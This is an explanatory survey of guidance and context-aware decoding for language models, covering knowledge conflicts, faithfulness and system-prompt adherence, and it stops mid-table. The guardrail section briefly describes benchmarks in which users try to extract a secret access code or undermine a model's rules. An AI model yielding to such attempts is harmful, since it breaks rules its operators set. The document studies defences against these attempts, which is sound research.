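Guidance is equivalent to changing the temperature only when the reference prediction gives every token the same probability. Guidance then raises each probability to the power 1 + α, which is the same as setting the temperature to 1/(1 + α). The more informative the reference prediction, the more guidance differs from a temperature change.

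Sanchez and colleagues expected guidance to resemble instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a base model to follow instructions, because both should make a model give more weight to its prompt. They compared Falcon-7B under guidance with its instruction-tuned version. The entropies were similar, but the most likely tokens mostly differed, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Sanchez and colleagues found that the base model's perplexities had a correlation of 0.83 with those of the instruction-tuned model, but only 0.70 when guidance was applied to the base model. By this measure too, guidance moved the base model away from its instruction-tuned version, although the agreement was better for longer prompts. They conclude that guidance and instruction tuning might complement each other.

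### Is it as good as a model twice the size?

Guidance doubles the computation per token, so a fair comparison is with a larger model that uses the same amount of computation. Sanchez and colleagues report that guidance improves a model as much as doubling its parameters. To test this, they plotted accuracy against computation for all their models, fitted one curve to the results with guidance and another to those without, and checked whether the curves differed.

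At a significance level of 0.01, five of the nine tests showed no difference. Guidance did better on LAMBADA and SciQ, and ordinary decoding did better on Winogrande and TriviaQA. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality, especially with only 15 models. To show equality, one would have to decide in advance how small a gap is negligible and then rule out anything larger. At the more common significance level of 0.05, only three tests would show no difference, since HellaSwag had a p-value of 0.012 and PIQA one of 0.030. The comparison also favoured guidance, because it used whichever guidance strength had worked best for each model.

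The benchmark scores, a more direct check, show that guidance can replace a doubling in model size on some tasks, but they don't support this as a general rule. At α = 0.5, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia with guidance beat the 2.8-billion-parameter version without it on LAMBADA, SciQ and the easy ARC questions, and lost on the other six tests. LLaMA-30B with guidance did better against LLaMA-65B, winning five tests, losing three and tying one. LLaMA-7B with guidance beat LLaMA-13B only on LAMBADA.

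Memory adds another complication. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, in what engineers call the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Guidance needs one cache for each run. If the small model's parameters take up P bytes and its cache C bytes per token, it needs P + 2CS bytes for S tokens. A model twice the size needs 2P + C′S, where C′ is its own cache per token. The two are equal at

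S = P / (2C − C′)

With round numbers of P = 14 gigabytes, C = 0.5 megabytes and C′ = 0.8 megabytes, the small model with guidance takes less memory than the large model below 70,000 tokens and more above that. One conversation rarely gets that long, but a service that handles many at once has to store the tokens of all of them.

### Tests on newer models

*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested guidance on five open-weight reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The strength was again 0.5, and the reference run replaced the question with the words "OUTPUT ERROR". One test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American school mathematics competition. Each model attempted the set eight times.

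| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | No guidance | Guidance at every token | Guidance at uncertain tokens | Share of tokens guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2 | 48.3 | 62.9 | 21% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6 | 72.9 | 82.9 | 9% |

Guidance at every token lowered the scores of four of the five models, though Qwen3-8B's fell by only one answer out of 240. Across the other tests, in general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, the average score rose by 3.5 points for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which started with the lowest. It fell by 2.7 points for Qwen3-32B, which started with the highest, and changed by less than one point for the rest. This fits the earlier pattern on BoolQ and TriviaQA.

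Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding in these other tests, which made DeepSeek-R1-7B repeat itself heavily on a set of graduate-level science questions. Part of the model's gain may have come from guidance reducing this repetition, much as it stops image models from repeating a background colour. On AIME, where they sampled instead, guidance at every token lowered the same model's score by almost six points.

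The last two columns are for the paper's own method, which applies guidance only where the entropy of the prediction is above a threshold, here 1. Its reference run keeps the question and the answer so far and adds "OUTPUT ERROR" at the end, so the method does not quite amplify the whole prompt. All five models improved at this threshold, but the results depend heavily on its value. At 0.5, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 51.7%, 11 points lower than at 1 and below its score without guidance. With only 30 problems, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

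Guidance should matter mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token. If the most probable token given the prompt is r times as likely as another, then at α = 0.5 the other token can overtake it only if the prompt has raised that token's relative probability by a factor of more than r². For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, this factor is about 1.6. For 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 9,800. In Qwen3-8B's answers to coding tasks, Yang and colleagues found that guidance left the top choice unchanged at most tokens, and that the changes were mainly where entropy was high.

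The few changes at confident tokens may still lower accuracy, because one wrong step can ruin a long calculation. On AIME, guiding only Qwen3-8B's more confident tokens lowered its score from 73.8% to 71.7%, while guiding only the uncertain ones raised it to 78.3%. The drop is only five answers, so it is weak evidence for this explanation.

Guidance at every token also took longer than the two runs alone would explain. On a set of five tests, Qwen3-14B took 2.7 times as long as it did without guidance, and Ling-mini-2.0 took 2.4 times as long. With guidance only at uncertain tokens, Qwen3-14B took about the same time as without any, which Yang and colleagues attribute to shorter answers.

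In Qwen3-8B-VL-Instruct, a model that also handles images, guidance at every token barely changed the score on one test of spatial understanding and lowered the scores on two others by about three points. Li and colleagues point out that instruction-tuned models, unlike base models, are trained to always respond to a prompt. Running them without one is outside what they learned in training, so the resulting prediction may be a poor baseline.

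A few researchers have also tried guidance on diffusion language models, which fill in the masked tokens of a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) reports that ordinary guidance barely changed the scores of one such model, LLaDA 8B, which went from 65.9% to 65.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 70.7% to 70.8% on GSM8K. An adaptive version, which masks the tokens the model is least confident about in the reference run, reached 73.5% on GSM8K. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) describes guidance for such models as recent, with only a few existing methods.

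### Who uses it

By 2024, two leading open-source libraries had adopted guidance, according to Sanchez and colleagues. These were Hugging Face's library and llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. The developers of llama.cpp later removed the command-line options for guidance strength and the negative prompt, in an update called *llama : refactor sampling v2 (#9294)*.

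Hobbyists still use guidance. In *CFG*, a documentation page for the chat program SillyTavern, kingbri lists three systems that support guidance for text and warns users that it needs more graphics memory. Sanchez also contributed to the page.

Elsewhere, simpler decoding rules are the norm. Wang and colleagues describe greedy decoding as widely used and temperature sampling as among the most common strategies. Li and colleagues likewise observe that few people who run language models use guidance, and in their own experiments the vision-language model generated its answers without it.

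## Does amplifying a supplied document make answers more faithful to it?

The document in a model's prompt sometimes contradicts what the model learned in training. In these cases, called knowledge conflicts, the model often answers from memory. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a LLaMA model was given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. Context-aware decoding is meant for such cases. Its reference run leaves out the document and so reflects memory alone, and amplification moves the answer away from what that run predicts.

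### The first experiments

In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested the method on eight models from four families. Only the two FLAN-T5 models had training in following instructions.

Two tests, both run with α = 1, covered knowledge conflicts. In MemoTrap, the model has to end a well-known saying with an unusual last word, such as "Better late than early". NQ-Swap is based on Natural Questions, a set of questions that come with a passage containing the answer. It replaces the answer in the passage with a different name, date or place, and counts the replacement as correct. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, without and with amplification, for the larger model of each family.

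| Model | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions (original passages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

The base models made little use of the passages without amplification, so it helped them even where nothing had been swapped. FLAN-T5-11B, which already used the passages well, gained only four points on NQ-Swap and lost three on the original questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's training on Natural Questions, but other models showed similar losses in later experiments.

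The tests on news summaries used an α of 0.5. ROUGE-L measured each summary's overlap with human summaries, and a classifier, FactKB, scored its faithfulness to the article. Both scores rose for all eight models on both datasets. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, LLaMA-30B's ROUGE-L rose from 25.8 to 31.8 and its FactKB score from 76.8 to 87.8.

Part of this gain may have come from the decoding rule. Shi and colleagues sampled the words of the summaries, and amplification usually concentrates the probability on fewer words, so it also reduces the chance of sampling a poor one. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found that greedy decoding beat this kind of sampling on the same dataset.

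### Summaries that answer a question

Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the news experiments with eight mostly different models and added two datasets in which the summary has to answer a question. Debatepedia covers debates and PubMedQA covers medical research. These are the averages over the eight models without amplification and at α = 0.5:

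| Dataset | ROUGE-L | FactKB |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 25.8 → 27.3 | 85.2 → 87.7 |
| XSum (news) | 19.7 → 19.4 | 50.1 → 58.1 |
| Debatepedia | 13.8 → 13.0 | 32.7 → 38.7 |
| PubMedQA | 24.0 → 23.1 | 89.1 → 93.3 |

The summaries became more faithful on all four datasets. On the question-based ones, however, they overlapped less with the human summaries, and the overlap fell further as α increased. Xu suspects this is because the human summaries in these datasets paraphrase heavily, so staying closer to the source does not make a model's summaries more similar to them.

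ROUGE-L fell most for the Flan-T5 models. At α = 0.3, the largest model's ROUGE-L fell from 18.6 to 14.5 on Debatepedia, while its FactKB score rose from 33.9 to 43.0. On PubMedQA, where its FactKB score was already 95.6, both scores fell. Neither score measures fluency directly, so amplification could also have changed the text's readability without affecting them.

Xu also timed the method on one graphics card, where each token took 0.077 seconds, compared with 0.042 without the method. The reference run omits the document, which saves some computation.

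### Where a fixed strength goes wrong

A fixed amplification strength suits NQ-Swap, where every passage contradicts the original answer and the passage's answer is always scored as correct. Real documents often agree with the model's memory, have little to do with the question, or contain errors. Even when a document is useful, only a few words of the answer may depend on it.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues use the example of how many times France has hosted the Summer Olympics. The answer was two until 2024 and has been three since. Suppose a model's training data predates the 2024 Games, and the model puts almost all the probability for the first word of its answer on "Two", "Three" and "Paris". The probabilities in this example are invented.

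| | Two | Three | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a document | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| With a document from 2022 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The same, amplified at α = 1 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| With a document from 2024 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The same, amplified at α = 1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

With the 2024 document, amplification corrects the answer, as intended. The 2022 document agrees with the model's memory that the answer is "Two", so it can't raise the probability of "Two" much. But the document mentions Paris often, which makes "Paris" 7.5 times as likely. Amplification therefore replaces the correct answer with "Paris", the start of a wrong or rambling one.

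In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died and supplied a passage naming Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly both with and without the passage, but with amplification it answered "Richard Harris", the first actor.

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures the problem by splitting Natural Questions according to whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory. At α = 1, Llama 2 13B's score rose from 38.5% to 40.5% on the questions with a conflict and fell from 73.1% to 67.5% on those without. On the questions without a conflict, the score of a 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model fell from 52.2% to 35.7%.

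### Amplifying only the contested tokens

Yuan and colleagues' method, COIECD, decides token by token whether to amplify. They assume that a document consistent with the model's memory should not make the next token unusually surprising or unsurprising. For each token v, they take its surprise with the document, −log p(v | document), and subtract the entropy of the prediction without the document. They then apply a softmax to the results and treat tokens with very high or very low values as conflicting.

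The entropy is the same number for every token, however, so the softmax cancels it. As written, the test depends only on the prediction with the document. At the recommended setting, it comes down to whether the most probable token has a rival at least about a quarter as likely. If it does, the top token and all such rivals count as conflicting. If it doesn't, the top token is left alone. (Tokens at the very bottom of the vocabulary also count as conflicting, but their probabilities are close to zero.)

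The score of a token is then

- log p(v | document) + α · shift(v) if the token is conflicting,
- log p(v | no document) + α · shift(v) if it is not.

Yuan and colleagues recommend α = 1, which makes the second line equal to log p(v | document). Non-conflicting tokens then keep their ordinary score, and the method amplifies only the conflicting ones.

This works in both Olympic examples. With the 2022 document, "Paris" is less than a quarter as likely as "Two", so the answer stays "Two". With the 2024 document, "Three" is nearly as likely as the top answer, and amplification raises its probability to 0.84.

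On Natural Questions items without a conflict, COIECD almost eliminated the losses. Llama 2 13B scored 72.4%, compared with 73.1% for ordinary decoding and 67.5% for a fixed strength. On the conflicting items it scored 39.9%, slightly below the 40.5% for a fixed strength. COIECD's advantage was smaller with passages from a search system, which are often irrelevant. On questions the model could not answer from memory, ordinary decoding and COIECD both scored 16.8%, and a fixed strength scored 16.2%.

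### Setting the strength by the size of the disagreement

AdaCAD, the method of Wang, Prasad and colleagues, sets α at each token to the JS divergence between the predictions with and without the document, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has no threshold. In the Olympic example, α is about 0.05 for the 2022 document, which changes almost nothing, and about 0.15 for the 2024 document, where "Three" overtakes "Two" at an α of about 0.10. AdaCAD therefore also gets both answers right, though the second only narrowly, by 0.46 to 0.42.

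The results for Llama 3 8B show the same caution. The figures are percentages of exact matches.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Fixed α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 47.8 | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 36.0 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 85.7 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| PopQA (less-known facts) | 80.5 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| HotpotQA (several steps) | 51.4 | 39.5 | 50.5 |
| TabMWP (sums from tables) | 52.2 | 26.6 | 53.0 |
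| Average | 60.4 | 49.1 | 62.5 |

AdaCAD kept about half of the fixed strength's gain on NQ-Swap and avoided most of the damage elsewhere. For this model, its average is two points above ordinary decoding, but the whole gain comes from NQ-Swap, and scores on the other five tests fell by an average of 0.3 points. Across all models and tests, AdaCAD beat the fixed strength by 14.2 points and ordinary decoding by only 2.4, so most of its lead over the older method comes from the harm done by a strength of 1.

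For long texts, Wang, Prasad and colleagues keep α at 0.3 or above, because summaries tend to open with generic words that are about equally likely with and without the document, so the divergence starts out low. On three summarisation datasets, AdaCAD raised AlignScore, another measure of faithfulness, by 4.2 points over ordinary decoding and 2.2 over a fixed strength of 0.5. The fixed strength therefore still helped with summaries, where the source document matters throughout and the model has little relevant knowledge from training.

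Later methods use more signals. *CoCoA* (2025) combines a different divergence with two measures of confidence. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts conflicts from the model's attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each part of its input.

### Leaving the prediction alone

Tao and Agrawal object that all these methods keep adjusting the scores even when the document adds nothing. Their method, No-Worse, goes through up to three steps at each token:

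1. If the JS divergence is at most 0.3 and the top token without the document leads the runner-up by at least 0.30, use the prediction without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the top token with the document leads by at least 0.05, use the ordinary prediction with the document.
3. Otherwise, use a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

With either Olympic document, the divergence is below 0.3 and "Two" leads by 0.82 without the document. No-Worse therefore answers "Two" both times, which is right for the 2022 document and wrong for the 2024 one. The thresholds determine how often No-Worse keeps the model's no-document answer. In a version with only the first step, raising the divergence threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of correct answers that stayed correct despite a misleading passage from 79% to 94%, but lowered accuracy on questions that needed the passage from 90% to 45%.

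The size of the benefit is unclear because the published results conflict. In the main table, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions with misleading passages is 66.0% with No-Worse, 36.2% with ordinary decoding and 11.4% with a fixed strength. In a table on the choice of thresholds, No-Worse reaches only 30.0% at the same settings. In a smaller test on 100 questions, it reaches 31%, against 29% for ordinary decoding.

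Little of the benefit comes from amplification, whatever the benefit's exact size. No-Worse reached the contrastive step for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing that step changed scores in the 100-question test by at most one point. Tao and Agrawal conclude that the important decision is which of the two predictions to use, and that mixing them is rarely necessary.

### When memory should win

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier contrastive methods treat the document as more reliable than memory. They distinguish correction, where only the document is right; resistance, where only memory is right; and agreement, where both are right.

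To build a test, they first asked each model every question in three phrasings without a document. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right all three times and as not knowing it if it was wrong all three times. They then added either a correct passage or one with a false answer swapped in, using 400 questions for each situation.

Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing, compares the probability of the top token in the two predictions. If it is higher with the document, the method amplifies the shift. If it is not, the method weakens it. In both cases the JS divergence, again scaled from 0 to 1, determines by how much:

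α = +JS if max p(v | document) > max p(v | no document), otherwise α = −JS

The table gives the average percentage of exact matches over four base models.

| Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 81.7 | 3.1 | 81.8 |
| Fixed α = 1 | 46.0 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| COIECD | 65.3 | 1.1 | 62.1 |
| AdaCAD | 77.3 | 2.0 | 76.8 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 83.3 | 22.1 | 85.2 |

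Ordinary decoding already followed false documents nearly every time, so amplification could not make this much worse. Adaptive Regime Routing kept more of the correct answers but still lost nearly four out of five. With this method, three of the four models did two to four points worse in correction than with ordinary decoding, and the average rose only because Llama 3 8B improved by 15.5 points. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

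A fixed strength scores low in correction and agreement partly because amplification also affects the token that ends an answer, and exact matching penalises any extra or missing word. Llama 3 8B often continued past the right answer. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it copied a whole sentence about Sudan from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or scraps of website text, probably because very rare tokens can have large ratios.

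Jiang and colleagues also work out at what strength a correction happens. The log odds between any two tokens change linearly with α, so if the wrong token is more probable without the document and the right one is more probable with it, the switch comes between α = −1 and α = 0. They still amplify when correcting, arguing that weaker settings give a correct document too little weight. But their analysis of correction leaves out the case that context-aware decoding was made for, in which the wrong answer is still more probable when the document is supplied. LLaMA's answer about Argentina is one example, and the invented 2024 Olympic document is another, with a switch at α = 0.10.

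Adaptive Regime Routing would get that Olympic question wrong. The top probability is 0.90 without the document and 0.50 with it, so the method would weaken the document's effect and answer "Two". But the same probabilities could come from a false document written in 2022 that claimed France had hosted three times, and then "Two" would be right. No rule that uses only the two predictions can distinguish these cases, so someone has to decide how far to trust the source.

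NQ-Swap and the resistance questions both put a false answer into a passage, but NQ-Swap counts repeating that answer as correct, while the resistance test gives credit for ignoring it. A model that scores high on one therefore tends to score low on the other. When there are several documents, which may also contradict each other, a method also has to estimate how useful each one is. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses this problem.

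### When it helps, does nothing or harms

Researchers promoting their own method have an incentive to choose tests that suit it. Those who use context-aware decoding only as a baseline don't have that incentive to favor it, though they may put less effort into tuning it.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tested amplification on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers each, the model received claims from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Amplification raised the share of right answers the model included from 52.5% to 56.2%. On QAMParI, where the answer is a list, the F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) rose from 13.5 to 17.5. When the task was to name people with a given occupation and birthplace, precision went from 65.9% to 63.6%, a change well within the margin of error.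 Training the same model to stick to the supplied claims worked better on all three tasks, with scores of 61.5%, 22.6 and 86.0%.

*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separated facts a model already knew from facts it didn't. For Llama 3.1 8B, context-aware decoding raised accuracy on unknown facts from 46.0% to 60.9% and lowered it on known facts from 90.1% to 81.6%. Two other Llama models showed the same pattern, with gains of 15 to 17 points and losses of 8 to 11.

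The broadest comparison is in *Accept or Repair* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), who tested six instruction-tuned models. They chose each method's strength using separate questions instead of fixing it at 1. The scores are averages over two tests with altered passages and three with ordinary ones.

| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
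| Instruction to answer only from the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| No-Worse | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

With a tuned strength, context-aware decoding lost only two points on ordinary passages, far less than in the tests that fixed α at 1. COIECD performed almost identically, presumably because amplification rarely changes the top choice when no other choice is nearly as probable. AdaCAD and No-Worse avoided the loss mainly by changing the predictions less, and No-Worse was hardly different from ordinary sampling.

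Lee and colleagues then checked whether the model's answer without amplification appeared in the passage. When it didn't, amplification helped with both altered and ordinary passages. When it did, amplification made little difference on altered passages and hurt on ordinary ones. It hurt most for answers the model was also likely to give without the passage, as one would expect, since the method subtracts the prediction from memory.

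Their own method, Accept-or-Repair, builds on this finding. It keeps the ordinary answer if that answer appears in the passage, and otherwise tries up to two amplified ones. Of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages, it turned only four into errors. Replacing the amplified answers with more ordinary samples lowered the overall score by three to four points, so amplification itself contributed to the result.

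Amplifying a document is therefore most useful as a second attempt, when the document is trustworthy and the first answer does not come from it. If the first answer already comes from the document, amplification can do little to improve it and can make it worse. Accept-or-Repair's main check only works for answers short enough to look up in the passage, and it would accept a false answer if the passage contained it.

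## Does amplifying a system prompt make a model follow it better?

A system prompt is supposed to govern a whole conversation, including replies to users who want something else, while a supplied document matters only for the words of an answer that depend on it. Amplifying the prompt should make a model keep to its role or rules more closely, but the model might also apply them where they don't belong.

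Sanchez and colleagues tested the method with human readers in 2023, using the small open chatbot GPT4All-J. They wrote 25 system prompts, mostly by editing the last words of the chatbot's default prompt. Instead of an "appropriate" response, the chatbot had to write, for example, a sad response, a rap, a mathematical proof or a Python program. The reference run kept the default prompt, so the shift reflected only the edit. They combined these prompts at random with 46 user questions. For each combination, the chatbot wrote one answer with ordinary decoding and one with guidance, at a strength drawn at random from α = 0 to α = 5. Volunteers compared the two answers without knowing which was which, and judged which one followed the system prompt better and which one followed the user's question better.

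The 71 volunteers cast 611 votes. At α = 2, the best strength, 75% preferred the guided answer for following the system prompt, but only 52% preferred it for relevance to the user's question. Guided answers became less relevant only at α = 3 and above.

If the votes were spread evenly, each strength received about 100, which gives a margin of error of eight to ten points. The gain in following the system prompt is therefore clear, but a moderate loss of relevance at α = 2 could have gone unnoticed. One published example at that strength shows such a loss. The chatbot was told to answer seductively, and a user asked about the band Halocene. The ordinary answer ignored the instruction and described the band's origins, singer and album. The guided answer had the right tone but contained almost no information about the band. Most of the 25 prompts also asked for a style that is easy to recognise,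 and each answer was the first in its conversation.

### Long conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, studied how well a model follows its system prompt as a conversation goes on. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be joyful. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the last message it had received with a fixed question and checked the answer with a small program, such as a language detector. Across 200 such conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own system prompt and also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen.

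Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in the model's attention. For each new token, a language model's attention heads work in parallel, each taking a weighted average of information from all the earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of the weight on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model was writing an answer, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The growing length of the text can't fully explain this pattern, because it would also have lowered the share steadily within each answer. Their geometric explanation, worked out for a simplified model, is that the tokens a model writes stay close to the system prompt in its internal representation, while a user's words can introduce new directions that compete with the prompt.

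This account of the drift is still a hypothesis, because the measurements show only that falling attention and falling obedience occur together. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore tried to restore the attention directly. Their method, split-softmax, changes the share π of the weight that falls on the system prompt to

π′ = π^k, with k between 0 and 1

and shrinks the weights of all other tokens so that the total is still 1. If the system prompt has 10% of the weight, k = 0.5 raises this to about 32%, and the share of everything else falls from 90% to 68%. The method needs no second run, but it does need access to the inside of the model.

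They compared split-softmax with guidance and with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. All three lower a model's performance on other tasks if they are strong enough, so a fair comparison uses settings that reduce the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by the same number of points. At such settings, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions as well as either alternative or better. Guidance worked very well in the first round but much less well in later ones. Repetition did best late in the conversation, though it used up a good part of the text the model can read at once. The comparison covered only five system prompts, combined in 20 ways.

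The formula suggests why guidance would fade. Guidance multiplies whatever effect the prompt still has, so it can do little once that effect is nearly gone. As an invented example, suppose that the system prompt asks for French, and that without it the model would begin a reply in French 3% of the time. In the first round, the prompt raises this to 30%, and amplification at α = 2 raises it to 99%. By the eighth round, the prompt raises it only to 4%, and the same amplification raises it to 7%. Repeating the prompt can renew its effect.

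Drift may also come from models imitating earlier answers in the conversation. *IHDec* (2026), which develops a contrastive method for conversations where users contradict the system prompt, found that models followed the system prompt less in conversations of several turns than in single-turn ones. It attributes much of this difference to imitation, since a model that has already answered in the user's preferred format tends to continue the pattern. Imitation would also explain why the copies of LLaMA2 picked up each other's instructions.

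How much newer models drift depends on the setting. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that accuracy declined steadily over conversations of up to 50 turns, even when the user set a single constraint at the start. When constraints arrived or changed along the way, accuracy fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of length between 4 and 10 turns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models without a system prompt moved only slightly from their usual assistant character in conversations about coding and writing, and furthest in those about therapy and philosophy.

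*ContextEcho* (2026) measured the same kind of drift in long coding sessions with 23 frontier models. Inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens once moved every model back towards its usual manner, and restating the instruction worked equally well on the test questions. A reminder this short adds almost no computation, while guidance doubles the computation for every token of the answer.

### Rules that users try to break

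In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) focused on guardrails, meaning rules that a response either keeps or breaks. The real system prompts they collected contained five guardrails on average. They applied guidance to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a run without the system prompt as the reference. They also used a plausibility constraint at β = 0.1, which brought modest gains by itself.

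Mu and colleagues used five tests, two of which come from RealGuardrails, a benchmark they built themselves. In its handwritten part, users make requests that fit or conflict with the rules. In its distractor part, the conversation contains up to 20 worked examples of an unrelated task. System-IFEval has exact instructions, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players try to extract a secret access code or get past it. S-RuLES consists of security tasks and children's games whose rules the user tries to undermine. The table shows the percentage of tests passed at α = 0, 0.5 and 1, including results for a version of the model that Mu and colleagues had trained further to follow system prompts.

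| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 51.9 / 54.4 / 55.6 | 66.5 / 66.1 / 66.1 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 63.3 / 78.2 / 76.8 | 81.3 / 82.1 / 83.9 |
| System-IFEval | 66.6 / 75.5 / 75.1 | 84.0 / 85.1 / 83.4 |
| TensorTrust | 55.4 / 59.8 / 61.0 | 77.8 / 78.8 / 79.2 |
| S-RuLES | 62.3 / 61.8 / 60.7 | 85.3 / 84.7 / 84.4 |

The original model gained 9 to 15 points on the distractors and the exact instructions, well beyond the margin of error of about four points. The gains on the handwritten tests and TensorTrust were smaller and less certain. On S-RuLES, where users try to get around the rules, guidance made almost no difference. Mu and colleagues tried two references there, one of which kept the system prompt and left out only the rules. The better reference reached 64.0% at its best strength, up from 62.3% without guidance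 in the same experiment. In their summary of results, they compare the 64.0% with 54.9% for the same model without guidance, which makes the gain look like nine points.

The method works best on the distractor tests, probably because both runs see the same examples of translation or role-play and tend to continue them. The subtraction cancels much of this tendency, as it does with repeated tokens in image models. Half of these tests spread the examples over several turns, so guidance doesn't always fail in longer conversations.

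Amplifying a system prompt may still fail when the user has contradicted it over several turns. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) tested OPAD, an existing method that also uses the difference between predictions with and without a set of principles, on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt in a single turn, OPAD raised the share of fully correct responses from 12.2% to 15.9%. When the conflicts came in multi-turn conversations, the share was 6.5% without OPAD and 6.1% with it.

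Further training worked better than guidance on every test Mu and colleagues ran, and by the widest margin on TensorTrust and S-RuLES. The training used about 150,000 example conversations and 30,000 pairs of a better and a worse response. Adding guidance to the trained model raised scores by at most 2.6 points, within the margin of error, even at the best of ten strengths for each test. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies a mechanism the model already has for obeying the system prompt. A model that already uses this mechanism well would have less to gain.

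The other training-free techniques they tried did worse than guidance. Split-softmax helped little, even when they applied it only to some of the middle layers, so its advantage in the LLaMA2 experiments may not extend to other models and tasks. Asking the model to check and edit its own answer helped on the distractors but slightly lowered the score on S-RuLES.

For exact instructions, an even simpler alternative is to put the constraints at the start of the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B followed 77.9% of the System-IFEval prompts in full with the constraints there, compared with 66.6% when they were in the system prompt. Moving them helped more than guidance at any strength and required no extra computation. A developer can't always do this, because the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over whatever a user writes.

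### Five models and exact instructions

Dong and colleagues ran the broadest test of amplified system prompts, using five instruction-tuned open models. They contrasted each custom system prompt with a default one, such as "You are a helpful and harmless assistant." They call α the system prompt strength. The table shows three of their tests. Each cell again has three figures, here for α = 0, 1 and 2. The figures are percentages, except for Prompt-Steering, where they are scores that are supposed to run from 0 to 1.

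| Model | IFEval, strict | Legitimate requests accepted | Off-topic requests refused | Prompt-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 / 65.0 / 60.3 | 53.3 / 36.5 / 25.1 | 65.5 / 76.2 / 86.0 | 0.60 / 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 / 68.0 / 61.0 | 88.8 / 83.8 / 75.0 | 33.1 / 46.5 / 59.2 | 0.69 / 0.76 / 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 / 70.4 / 65.6 | 90.4 / 79.9 / 73.1 | 51.9 / 61.3 / 78.6 | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.83 |
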